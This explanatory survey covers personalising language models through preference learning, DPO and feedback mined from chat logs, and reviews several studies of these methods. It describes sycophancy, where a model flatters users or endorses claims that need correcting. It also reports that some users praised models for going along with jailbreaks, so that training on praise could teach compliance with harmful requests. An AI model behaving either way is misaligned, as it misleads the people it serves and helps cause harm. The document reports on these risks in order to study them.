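# Personalising language models from conversational feedback, synthetic users and demonstrations

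## What it means to fit a language model to one person

Personalising a large language model means adapting its answers to a particular user's taste in length and tone, background knowledge, way of writing, or values. A large language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, computing at each step how probable each possible next piece is. A chat assistant such as ChatGPT is a language model that its developer has trained further to answer people's requests. This further training normally combines the judgements of many people to produce one model for all of them, although they often disagree about what a good answer is.

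### How a chat model learns from preferences

Developers build chat models in stages, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* outlines. Pre-training on billions or trillions of examples produces a base model. Post-training then refines it through supervised fine-tuning (more training on selected examples) and reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. In mathematics or programming, the reward can come from an automatic check. Most everyday requests have no such check, so developers use a learned reward instead. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes both kinds of reward for one recent model.

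The learned reward comes from preference pairs. A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, one of which somebody has marked as preferred. To get from choices to numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each answer a score r, its reward, and derives from the scores the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

```
P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)
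```

σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the gap between the rewards. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

A reward model is trained to score answers as people would. It is typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, and training adjusts it to make the choices in the data as probable as possible under the formula. Reinforcement learning then shifts the chat model towards answers with high rewards, minus a penalty for drifting from the model it started as (the reference model). The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only for text resembling its training data. A setting called β controls the penalty's strength.

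This procedure involves several models and a good deal of computation. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to leave out the separate reward model. Their starting point is that the best possible outcome of the reinforcement learning step has a known form: each answer's probability is its probability under the reference model, multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled so that everything adds up to 1. Turned around, the equation expresses the reward through the two probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, so that term cancels. What remains is a loss, a quantity for training to make small, that involves nothing but the chat model π, the reference model π_ref and the preference pairs:

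```
loss = −log σ( β·log[ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β·log[ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] )
```

The prompt is x, the preferred answer y_w and the rejected one y_l, and training minimises the average loss over all pairs. This is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Before training, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with β = 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.63. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly for pairs the model still ranks the wrong way round.

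### What a shared reward loses

Neither formula has a term for the person who made the choice. DPO changes the optimisation method, but *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) observes that it still assumes a single reward. Pooled preference training trains one model on many people's preferences without recording who held which.

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, illustrates the problem with aggregating preferences using a population in which 60% want direct answers and 40% want caveats. Suppose the same split applies to length, so that 60% of people always choose the short answer and 40% always choose the long one. Short answers win 60% of comparisons in the pooled data, so the reward model learns a gap of log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. It would learn the same gap if nobody cared much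 and each person picked the short answer six times out of ten, so the pooled data can't distinguish firm disagreement from mild indifference.

Optimisation then exaggerates the majority's preference. If the reference model writes short and long answers equally often and β is 0.1, the formula for the best outcome gives odds of exp(0.41/0.1), or roughly 58 to 1, in favour of a short answer. The trained model therefore writes short answers over 98% of the time.

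If the model answers briefly with probability p, the share of people it satisfies is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), which never exceeds 60%, so no other mixture would do better. Copying the population's proportions, with p = 0.6, satisfies only 52%. A medium-length answer might be tolerable to everyone or might irritate both groups. In this simple case, a model with information about who is asking could satisfy everyone.

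Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information "hidden context". They prove that standard preference training ranks answers by a voting rule, the Borda count, which places each answer by its average chance of beating the alternatives. This rule ignores how strongly users prefer one answer to another. Their example is an assistant for college applicants, most of whom come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If, to use invented numbers, 80% of users gain 1 point each when the assistant leaves the grant out and 20% lose 10 points each, leaving it out makes users worse off by 1.2 points on average but still wins 80% of the comparisons. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) contains a related proof that a single reward cannot align a model with diverse preferences.

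The 60% ceiling assumes that the prompt reveals nothing about the user's preferences. In practice it often does reveal something, because a user can ask for a detailed answer, and people who want different things tend to ask different questions. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PRISM-X* that pooled training can pick up such patterns and so provide some of the effect of personalisation without any data on individuals. How much real personalisation adds beyond this has to be measured.

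### Evidence about one person

Preference pairs can describe an individual too, but each pair gives little information. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) notes that N choices can distinguish at most 2^N kinds of user, so ten choices can distinguish at most 1,024. The pairs also do not record why the user made each choice. Personalisation methods therefore add other evidence, mainly from conversation, synthetic users and demonstrations.

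People react to an assistant's answers by correcting them, rephrasing the request or saying thanks. An unprompted reaction to the last answer is naturally occurring feedback. It has a polarity, positive or negative, and may also have content, meaning what was wrong or what the user wanted. "Shorter, please" has both, while a bare "no" has only polarity. Such feedback requires no extra work from the user and arises from real needs. But many people leave without reacting, and a rephrased question can mean that the answer was poor or that the user has thought of something better to ask.

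Researchers can also invent users. A persona is a short text describing a user's traits or preferences, and a synthetic user is an invented persona with preferences assigned by a language model. Singh and colleagues used synthetic users because preference data sorted by person is slow and difficult to collect. Synthetic users are plentiful and their preferences are known exactly, but it is an open question whether real people would choose the same way. The same doubt applies to simulated users, which are language models that play a user by conversing or by judging answers.

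A demonstration is a piece of the user's own work, or the user's edit of a draft. Ten old e-mails show how a user greets people, how blunt they are and how long their sentences are, including habits they might never think to list as preferences. The e-mails provide much more information than a choice between two drafts, neither of which the user would have written. But demonstrations exist only for things the user has already done, and a sample does not show which of its features are deliberate and which are incidental.

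Research on conversation draws on a few public datasets:

- Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, released one million conversations that visitors to a free website held with 25 models between April and August 2023. The dataset has no preference labels.
- Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, gave people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for consent to publish their chats, and collected about a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024. About 41% of them go beyond a single exchange, and only those leave room for a reaction.
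- Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated the answers. Every rating links to a profile of the person who gave it.

That link makes PRISM unusual. WildChat identifies users only by a scrambled form of their internet address, which several people may share and which may change. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses a larger, later release of WildChat and treats its results about individual users with caution. After cleaning, that dataset has 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses, or fewer than 1.4 per address on average, which is very little data for learning a person's preferences.

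### Where the learning is kept

The simplest way to personalise a model is through text in the prompt. The system puts a description of the user, or some past exchanges, in front of each request, without changing the model itself. One example is a memory, which is stored text about a user that an assistant reads in later conversations. The user can, at least in principle, read and correct the text. But the model has to process it again for every answer, and a long history must be shortened, which loses detail. Gârbacea also argues that prompts can steer a model's surface behaviour, but that it is hard to change its underlying reasoning this way.

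A user embedding replaces the text with learned numbers that represent one user and go into the model with the prompt. Kirk and colleagues trained such embeddings for PRISM-X. An embedding is compact. Because it consists of numbers, it can capture tendencies that the user never put into words, but nobody can read it and spot an error.

The remaining place is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to its input. Keeping a complete model for each user would be very expensive, so developers can instead train a small add-on per person, often with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), and leave the rest of the model fixed. Changing the weights can alter behaviour more deeply than a prompt can, but an error is harder to find in the weights than in a written profile.

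*YNTP-100* (2025) divides the field more coarsely, by whether the weights change. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), the best technique depends on the available data, the computing budget and the degree of personalisation required. Gârbacea expects combinations of techniques to work best, with prompts for the immediate situation and training for lasting preferences.

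### Win rates and judges

Researchers usually compare two models by giving both the same prompts and asking which answer to each prompt is better. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which its answer is preferred. A rate of 50% means no difference, and 73% corresponds to a Bradley–Terry gap of 1. A win rate means little unless the opponent is named, since a weak model is easy to beat. It also counts a narrow win the same as a decisive one.

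Human verdicts are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers often rely instead on an LLM judge, a language model that decides which of two answers is better. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, reported that GPT-4 agreed with people over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. They also reported that LLM judges tend to favour longer answers and answers in a particular position, usually the first. A common precaution is to ask the judge twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and count a win only if both verdicts match.

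These biases have since changed. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) examined five later judges and found that the order of the answers hardly mattered, but four of the five strongly favoured answers with visible formatting over the same content in plain prose. Only some still preferred longer answers. A personalised model that has only learned to write longer or more heavily formatted answers could therefore be judged better without suiting anyone in particular.

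A judge used for personalisation also has to reproduce one person's taste. A judge that matched the majority perfectly would be wrong about every member of the 40% who like long answers. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) tested the obvious remedy, which is to give the judge a persona, and found that these judges agreed poorly and inconsistently with the real people. Agreement did rise above 80% on two-way choices where the judge expressed high certainty.

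### Satisfying a user and serving a user

A preference pair records which reply somebody preferred when they read it. A man who asks for comments on a business plan with a serious arithmetical mistake may well prefer a reply that praises the plan, even though one that points out the mistake would help him much more. The Bradley–Terry formula does not distinguish what he prefers from what helps him, because its reward represents only how likely a reply is to be chosen.

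Sycophancy is excessive agreement with a user, flattery, or mirroring of the user's views. Agreeing with a correct statement is just accuracy, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count only inappropriate agreement, where a model endorses a claim, preference or self-assessment when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, distinguish agreement sycophancy, where a model flatters the user's self-image, from perspective sycophancy, where it frames information from the user's point of view. They concede that deciding how much perspective sycophancy is too much requires a value judgement. For example, explaining a tax reform in terms a socialist finds natural might be good teaching or pandering.

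A filter bubble is a narrowing of the information or views a person encounters, caused by a system adapting to that person. It can form without sycophancy, because a user might receive only accurate answers, free of flattery, and still hear just one side of each dispute over a year. Unlike sycophancy, which can appear in a single answer, a filter bubble is visible only across many.

Personalisation makes both problems more pressing because it removes a crude safeguard. In pooled training, one person's wish for constant agreement affects only a few of the thousands of judgements the model learns from. A model fitted to that person alone can learn the wish in full, and in the data it looks just like a wish for short answers. Gârbacea proposes bounded personalisation, which adapts to legitimate differences between people but holds safety constraints fixed for everybody. This is easy to apply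 to answer length but much harder to apply to preferences about how a model should treat the user's own opinions, because somebody other than the user may have to decide which of those preferences are legitimate.

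## Extracting feedback from a million chat logs, and the dispute over its value

A chat log records a model's answers and people's reactions to them. Companies that run chat models accumulate these logs anyway, so feedback extracted from them could cost much less than judgements from paid annotators. Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from this feedback.

### Early work on learning from dialogue

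*Dialog-based Language Learning* (Weston, 2016) studied the idea with simulated conversations. A program playing a teacher told a short story about people moving between rooms, asked where one of them was, and reacted to the answer. Weston built ten versions of the task, with reactions ranging from a bare "that's incorrect" to a hint or the correct answer. In most versions, a separate reward signal also marked some or all of the correct answers.

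A neural network can learn from such rewards by imitating the rewarded answers and ignoring the rest. Weston's alternative, forward prediction, trains the network to predict the teacher's next remark from the question and the answer. In the version without rewards, forward prediction reached 98 to 100% accuracy, while imitation reached only 20 to 29% because there were no rewarded answers to imitate. The training data did not label which words meant approval, but the network had to work out the right answer to predict whether the teacher would say yes or no, so it also learned to answer. On a larger set of questions about films, accuracy without rewards was 53 to 60%.

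Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, replaced the simulated teacher with crowd workers who made small talk with a chatbot. The bot estimated from each message how satisfied the person was. When the estimate was low, it asked "What should I have said instead?" and stored the reply for training. In the test, the bot had to pick the line a person had written from 20 candidates. With 20,000 ordinary training examples, it chose correctly 30.3% of the time. Adding 60,000 pieces of feedback and 60,000 messages from apparently satisfied people raised this to 39.7%. With 131,000 ordinary examples, the gain shrank to 1.6 points, from 44.7% to 46.3%.

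Hancock and colleagues also tried training the bot on its own replies that people seemed to like, but accuracy fell from 30.3% to 22.7% with the smaller training set and from 44.7% to 40.4% with the larger one. A reply that pleases someone can still be a poor example to copy, and researchers met this problem again when they began to use praise from real chat logs.

### Five kinds of reaction

The crowd workers gave feedback because the bot asked for it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for feedback that nobody had requested. One of the three read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in the LMSYS-Chat-1M dataset. After the removal of offensive conversations and those not in English, 223 remained, and 77 of these contained 101 cases of feedback. Four of the five categories are negative:

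| Category | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat or rephrase | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Make aware with correction | "No, I wanted you to..." | 18 |
| Make aware without correction | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Ask for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Positive feedback | "Thank you!" | 9 |

A user who rephrases restates the request without mentioning the answer, while a user who corrects explains what is wrong with the answer. Requests for clarification are the mildest negative category, since the answer may have been broadly right but incomplete.

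Don-Yehiya and colleagues report that about 30% of conversations contain feedback. Their counts work out to 35% of the 223 conversations they kept, or 26% of the original 300. Both figures exclude single-exchange conversations, which make up most of the dataset.

A second annotator reread the first 100 conversations. On whether a message contained feedback at all, the two annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.65. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

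```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.65 is good but still leaves considerable disagreement. When both annotators saw feedback, they chose the same category 79% of the time.

The same categories appeared much less often in the 2019 chatbot data, where an earlier study had found only 11 cases in 100 conversations. Don-Yehiya and colleagues infer that people give more feedback as models improve. But the two groups of users also had different aims, and a crowd worker paid to make small talk has less reason to correct a chatbot than someone who needs working code.

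### From 300 conversations to a million

To find feedback automatically, Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave each conversation to Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, with a prompt that defined the five categories and included a short example of each. They instructed the model to copy out any user text that contained feedback, name its category, and return both in a fixed format. A script then discarded any result whose category was not one of the five or whose quoted text did not appear in the user's messages.

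They checked the method against the 101 cases found by hand. An extracted passage counted as correct if it lay inside a hand-marked passage and was at least half as long. The model returned 134 passages, of which 58 were correct. Precision is the share of extracted passages that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that the method finds:

```
precision = 58 / 134 = 0.43
recall    = 58 / 101 = 0.57
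```

Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimated a recall of 0.58 by repeatedly resampling the data, so the method misses over two-fifths of the real cases. More than half of what it extracts is not feedback by the human annotator's standard. Only 38 of the correctly extracted passages also had the right category, and counting only these lowers precision to 0.28 and recall to 0.38. However, the method did not confuse positive with negative feedback in the passages it extracted correctly.

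Some of the errors are debatable. One user asked a model how it worked, received a general description, and then asked "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral labelled this a request for clarification, while the human annotator took it to be a new question.

The list of categories was essential. When the model was prompted only for text that showed how satisfied the user was, it returned 693 passages, none of which matched a hand-marked case. It often picked out the user's original request, which came before there was any reply to react to. Having the model rate its confidence did not help, because it gave the top score to over 96% of its extractions.

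Don-Yehiya and colleagues then ran the method on all 334,319 conversations in the dataset that were long enough. It produced 173,859 examples of feedback from 115,312 conversations. If the precision of 0.43 held throughout, about 75,000 of the examples would be genuine. Negative examples outnumbered positive ones by about 15 to 1, compared with roughly 10 to 1 in the hand count. Don-Yehiya and colleagues find the imbalance unsurprising, since users may get a better answer by correcting a model but not by thanking it.

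### A result with a weak baseline

To test whether the data was useful, Don-Yehiya and colleagues fine-tuned three models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 7 billion parameters, on 8,448 positive examples. This trained them to imitate answers that users had praised. For each size, a human annotator compared 100 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written which. The fine-tuned models had win rates of 69%, 81.5% and 77%.

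Their opponents were the same models before fine-tuning. These were base models, with no training in answering requests, so almost any set of decent conversations would have taught them something useful. Don-Yehiya and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning the 7-billion model on the same number of randomly chosen chats. Two reward models and GPT-4 then judged the results. All the figures below are win rates against the base model:

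| Training data | Eurus reward model | FsfairX reward model | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random chats | 64% | 68% | 75% |
| Praised answers | 70% | 72% | 78% |
| Praised answers, then negative examples too | 74% | 75% | 79% |

Random chats account for most of the improvement. Choosing answers that users had praised added 6, 4 and 3 percentage points.

The last row adds a further training stage on negative examples. Chat logs rarely contain the preference pairs that DPO requires, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues used KTO, a related method that requires only single answers marked good or bad. This added between 1 and 4 points. The gains from feedback are consistent across the three judges but small, and the training uses only whether the feedback was positive or negative.

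### What people praise

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) questioned whether praise and complaints were good training signals. They annotated every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat, and later dropped one of the 75 because of an annotation error. In the WildChat sample, feedback appeared in 30 of the 34 second user messages and in 85 of the 86 user messages from the fifth onwards.

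These rates are far higher than the earlier 30%, partly because they count messages instead of conversations. The LMSYS conversations were also already known to contain feedback, but that doesn't explain the WildChat rates, since Liu and colleagues drew those conversations at random. One of their examples of implicit feedback is a request to label an axis in a plot, which another annotator might regard as the next step in the task. The measured frequency of feedback therefore depends heavily on what the annotator counts as feedback. Researchers at Meta later made their own count for WildChat.

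Automatic extraction also did worse on this more complete annotation. GPT-4o-mini found 27% of the feedback at 76% precision with the 2024 prompt, and 36% at 61% precision with a new prompt that included worked examples.

For each dataset, Liu and colleagues then compared 1,000 user requests that had led to praise with 1,000 that had led to complaints and 1,000 chosen at random. An automatic scorer rated the requests that led to praise as slightly more toxic than the others. In LMSYS they also had the lowest average quality, scoring 0.18 on a scale that covered qualities like specificity and difficulty, compared with 0.31 for random requests. In WildChat they had the highest, at 0.33.

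Liu and colleagues found that many of the LMSYS examples they read came from attempts at jailbreaking, or getting a model to ignore its safety restrictions. Users praised the model for going along with a harmful request, often to encourage it to continue. Liu and colleagues did not count these cases, and the difference in toxicity is small, so it is unclear what share of praise comes from jailbreaking. But the 8,448 praised answers in the 2024 experiment came from the same dataset, and training on praise without checking why users gave it could teach a model to comply with harmful requests.

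### Rewriting the answers people complained about

Because praise seemed unreliable, Liu and colleagues concentrated on complaints. They wanted to know whether the content of a complaint could produce a better answer, and whether training on that answer would improve a model. For each answer that had drawn a complaint, GPT-4o-mini wrote two replacements, one using only the user's request and the other using the request, the original answer and the complaint.

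A reward model compared the two replacement answers. When it was given the user's complaint, it scored the answer written with feedback higher in 48% of LMSYS cases and 44% of WildChat cases, so the feedback gave no advantage. When it was given only the original request, the figures fell to 19% and 9%.

This comparison changes two things at once, because the prompt with feedback also included the unsatisfactory answer. That answer usually came from a weaker model, and GPT-4o-mini may have reused too much of it. Any harm from the old answer could have cancelled out a benefit from the complaint.

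Liu and colleagues went on to fine-tune two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 conversations in each condition. They tested them on two sets of questions, with GPT-4 as judge. MT-Bench has 80 short two-part questions written by researchers. WildBench has 1,024 longer and more complex requests from real users, of which they used 500. Higher scores are better, and the two scales are unrelated:

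| Benchmark | Model and data | Random requests, answered from scratch | Requests that drew complaints, answered from scratch | Requests that drew complaints, answered with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.37 | 6.53 | 6.68 |
| MT-Bench | Mistral, LMSYS | 6.02 | 5.87 | 5.86 |
| MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildChat | 6.19 | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| MT-Bench | Mistral, WildChat | 5.96 | 5.77 | 6.32 |
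| WildBench | Vicuna, LMSYS | 28.9 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| WildBench | Mistral, LMSYS | 49.0 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildBench | Vicuna, WildChat | 28.7 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildBench | Mistral, WildChat | 56.2 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

On MT-Bench, training on answers written with feedback beat training on random requests in three of four cases. On WildBench it did worse in all four, and Vicuna scored below the 26.0 it had before any of this training. The largest fall, for Mistral trained on WildChat, was more than 24 points.

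Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear and detailed, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows them less closely. This is plausible because they trained the model to produce the feedback-based answer from the original request, without the complaint. If a user asked for a summary and then complained that it was not in French, the model would learn to answer the original request in French.

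They also repeated the polarity-only approach, using KTO to push models towards praised answers and away from criticised ones. Vicuna's MT-Bench score hardly changed and its WildBench score fell. Mistral improved more, especially with WildChat data, but remained far behind the versions trained on GPT-4o-mini's new answers.

### Using complaints as negative examples

A different training method gave better results on WildBench. In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used WildChat conversations that GPT-4 had labelled for user satisfaction. Users expressed dissatisfaction in about 12% of the conversations and satisfaction in 5%. They trained Qwen2.5 models with DPO on pairs of answers made from the dissatisfied cases. The rejected answer in each pair was the one the user had complained about. The model being trained wrote the preferred answer after being shown the complaint and told to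 improve. It wrote new preferred answers after each round of training.

The 7-billion-parameter model's WildBench score rose from 48.7 to 51.7, and the 14-billion model's from 55.1 to 58.3. On AlpacaEval 2, another benchmark with an LLM judge, the smaller model's win rate rose from 37.7% to 46.6%. After a correction for answer length, it rose only from 39.7% to 42.7%, so longer answers probably produced a good part of the uncorrected gain.

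Wang and colleagues also tested SPIN, a method that treats answers that satisfied users as preferred and the model's own as rejected. The smaller model's WildBench score dropped to 37.9 after two rounds. Hancock and colleagues had found something similar with their chatbot's well-received replies. The drop may have little to do with satisfaction itself, however, because the answers in WildChat came from versions of ChatGPT used in 2023 and 2024, and imitating them could harm a newer model whether or not users had liked them. The same caution applies to the gains from dissatisfaction, since moving away from old answers might help even where nobody had complained.

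DRIFT shows at least that a model can be trained on users' complaints and still score better on WildBench. Liu and colleagues trained models to imitate corrected answers, while Wang and colleagues trained them to prefer a new answer to the failed one.

### The reply: repairing deliberate errors

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) blamed the evaluation for the disappointing results. They argued that feedback does improve answers but that automatic judges fail to detect the improvement.

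To know for certain whether an answer had improved, they started with answers that contained a known error. They took 500 difficult user requests, mostly in programming, mathematics and logic, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Gemini 3 Flash then damaged each answer in four ways, changing as little as possible:

- It reversed cause and effect, so that a rise in interest rates caused high inflation instead of following from it.
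- It left out something essential, such as the condition in a database command that limits a deletion to inactive users.
- It swapped one name for a related one, such as the numpy software library for pandas.
- It inverted a piece of logic, so that an installation went ahead only if the user was not an administrator.

Human annotators checked 64 of the damaged answers and judged 92% of them clearly wrong. For each answer, Gemini also wrote a short, casual complaint like one a real user might type.

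A large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, then tried to improve the 2,000 damaged answers, once with the complaint and once without it. Both attempts started from the damaged answer, so this comparison, unlike that of Liu and colleagues, isolates the effect of the feedback. Gemini 3.1 Pro read the complaint and judged whether each new answer had dealt with it. Gemini 3 Flash repaired 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without. For Qwen3-8B, Don-Yehiya and colleagues give 77.9% and 42.7% in their text but 80.8% and 49.2% in their tables, a gain of more than 30 percentage points either way.

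The complaints in this experiment explained how to fix the error. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested vaguer complaints on a smaller sample. When the complaint identified the problem but not the solution, the large model fixed 92.8% of the errors and the small one 65.9%. When the complaint was only that the answer was wrong, the figures were 89.7% and 59.5%. A bare signal that the answer was wrong therefore helped a little, and the content of the complaint helped considerably more, especially for the weaker model.

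They repeated the test on 1,000 cases of feedback from real conversations. The large model dealt with the complaint in 89% of cases when given the feedback and 70% without it. For the small model, the figures were 53% and 26%.

### Judges that miss the repair

Gemini 3.1 Pro also compared the two new answers directly, this time with a prompt that contained the conversation and both answers but not the complaint. For the large model, it chose the answer written without feedback in 37.8% of the artificial cases and the one written with feedback in 27.2%, and rated the rest as ties. On real conversations the gap was wider, at 55.4% to 32.5%.

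Some of these verdicts could be right, because a model can repair an error unaided and improve other things as well. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore looked only at cases in which the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem and the other had not. A good judge should choose the repaired answer nearly every time:

| Cases in which only the answer with feedback fixed the problem | Number | Judge chose the repaired answer |
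|---|---|---|
| Artificial errors, large model | 205 | 54.6% |
| Artificial errors, small model | 574 | 80.8% |
| Real feedback, large model | 215 | 34.0% |
| Real feedback, small model | 274 | 54.0% |

The judge can detect most of these errors when two answers are otherwise identical. When it compared the original o3 answer with the damaged copy, it chose the original at least 96.6% of the time for every type of error. That comparison is simpler than judging a model's rewrite, which also changes the answer's wording, layout and level of detail.

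Don-Yehiya and colleagues offer two explanations for the misses. One is that models have trouble judging the errors they have trouble fixing. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash choose between two answers by Qwen, only one of which contained the repair. Gemini chose correctly in 87.7% of cases where it could fix the same error unaided, and in 72.2% where it had needed feedback. The higher score for the small model's answers in the table fits this explanation, since errors that Qwen can't fix are often easy for Gemini.

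The other explanation is that style sways the judges. Models made more changes to facts, logic and completeness when they had feedback, and more to tone and formatting when they didn't. In a further test, the large model rewrote its own unrepaired answers a second time, again with or without feedback. In 123 cases, only the version with feedback fixed the error, and the judge chose that version in 34.2% of them.

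### How far the reply succeeds

The evidence on artificial errors is strong because the errors are known, and a human check of a sample of the automatic verdicts on whether each answer was repaired gave a kappa of 0.81. The more informative result is that an LLM judge often chooses the answer that still contains the error. It is less surprising that a model repairs more errors when someone explains how to fix them.

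The evidence from real conversations is much weaker. There, the automatic verdicts agreed with the human annotator with a kappa of only 0.24. As a hypothetical example, if both accepted 80% of answers, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.24 would mean they actually agreed about 76% of the time.

Those verdicts determined which answers counted as repaired, and therefore which cases entered the last two rows of the table. The judge chose the large model's answer with feedback in 32.5% of all real conversations, and in only 34.0% of the 215 cases where that answer should always have won. Either the judge missed nearly every real repair, or many of the 215 cases lacked the clear difference indicated by the automatic verdicts. The second possibility is hard to rule out because kappa was low. For the small model, the figure rose from 35.0% to 54.0%, so the selection was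 not meaningless.

The measure also favours answers written with feedback, because the automatic verdict depends on whether an answer does what the complaint asked, and only one of the two models had read the complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledge that, on real data, following the feedback does not guarantee a better answer. They had no human verdicts on the direct comparisons, because their annotators found the long, technical answers too difficult to compare.

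The reply explains some of Liu and colleagues' results better than others. A judge that is not shown the complaint may well undervalue an answer that responds to it, which fits the 19% and 9% in the earlier comparison. But feedback still showed no advantage when the earlier reward model was given the complaint, and the 2026 study did not make a direct comparison of that kind.

The reply also involved no training, though Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect its findings to carry over. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, had measured how trained models answered entirely new questions. GPT-4 judged both of Liu and colleagues' benchmarks with the same instructions, and the models trained on feedback mostly gained on one and lost on the other. A general bias in GPT-4 against feedback-based answers would not by itself produce that pattern.

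### Feedback that applies to one person

Before the experiment on real conversations, Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed about half of the feedback. One of their examples is a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The feedback is clear and following it would help that user, but a model that learned from it to give everyone a vegan recipe would serve most people worse.

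They therefore had Gemini 3 Flash decide whether each piece of feedback would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question. Feedback about factual errors, faulty logic, safety problems and crucial omissions qualified, while complaints about tone, requests for a shorter answer and anything specific to the user's situation did not. Gemini kept 47.9% of the cases. A human annotator reviewed 165 of its decisions and agreed with 86% of them.

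Liu and colleagues did not describe such a filter, and they left open whose preferences a model should follow when people disagree. If half of their feedback was also personal, their training data contained many answers that suited one user but had no basis in the request. That could explain at least part of the drop on WildBench, where a good answer has to follow the instructions closely. Repeating their training with filtered feedback would test this.

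The filter removes the feedback that is more useful for personalisation. Comments such as "Make it vegan" and "I don't like your tone" reveal the user's preferences. A factual correction shows what was wrong with the answer but very little about the person who made it. The repair rates for real conversations come from feedback that had passed the filter, so they don't show how well a model can use feedback about personal preferences.

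Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, keep some of this material. Their system, SLIFT, splits each message into separate points, because one message can contain a correction, a preference and a new request. A point is a "Fix" if every answer that fully satisfies the original request must have the property the user mentions, as when the user corrects a wrong fact. It is a "Spec", or optional refinement, if only some of those answers have the property, as when the user wants an analogy from the kitchen. A point that is unclear, contradicts the request or raises a new task is "Null", and the system learns nothing from it.

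SLIFT trains two LoRA add-ons for the same model. The first learns the Fixes as default behaviour through self-distillation, which trains a model to answer as it would if it could see the feedback. The second learns from the Specs. It reads the request and the first add-on's answer, then either leaves the answer unchanged or recommends a refinement.

This keeps an optional wish from becoming the default for every request. But the second add-on has no information about who is asking, so it learns which refinements suit which tasks. It could learn that an analogy often helps when explaining physics, but not that a particular user is vegan, so that user would have to say so again when asking for the next recipe.

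To use that kind of feedback, a system has to recognise the same person in later conversations, which is difficult with the public chat logs. It also has to work out whether each remark reflects a lasting preference or only the current situation. Somebody who asks for a vegan recipe may be vegan or may be cooking for a guest, and somebody who asks for a shorter answer may always prefer short answers or may be short of time that day. A single conversation is rarely enough to tell, so the system needs several from the same user.

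## Training on real conversations with a persona for each user

Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI) trains a model on chat logs, taking account of who wrote each message. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) at Meta developed two versions of it in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*. They grouped WildChat conversations by user, had a language model summarise each user's messages as a short persona, and trained a single model for all users to adapt its answers to the persona in its prompt.

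### How often users react

Jin and colleagues first had GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat's multi-turn conversations:

| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| Initial request | 27.07% |
| New request | 40.40% |
| Renewed attempt with feedback | 26.51% |
| Renewed attempt without feedback | 4.77% |
| Praise | 1.25% |

Renewed attempts with feedback outnumber messages of praise 21 to 1. Jin and colleagues say praise is rare because satisfied users often just leave. After the fifth turn, renewed attempts with feedback make up 83% of messages. They average 272 characters, compared with 725 for an initial request.

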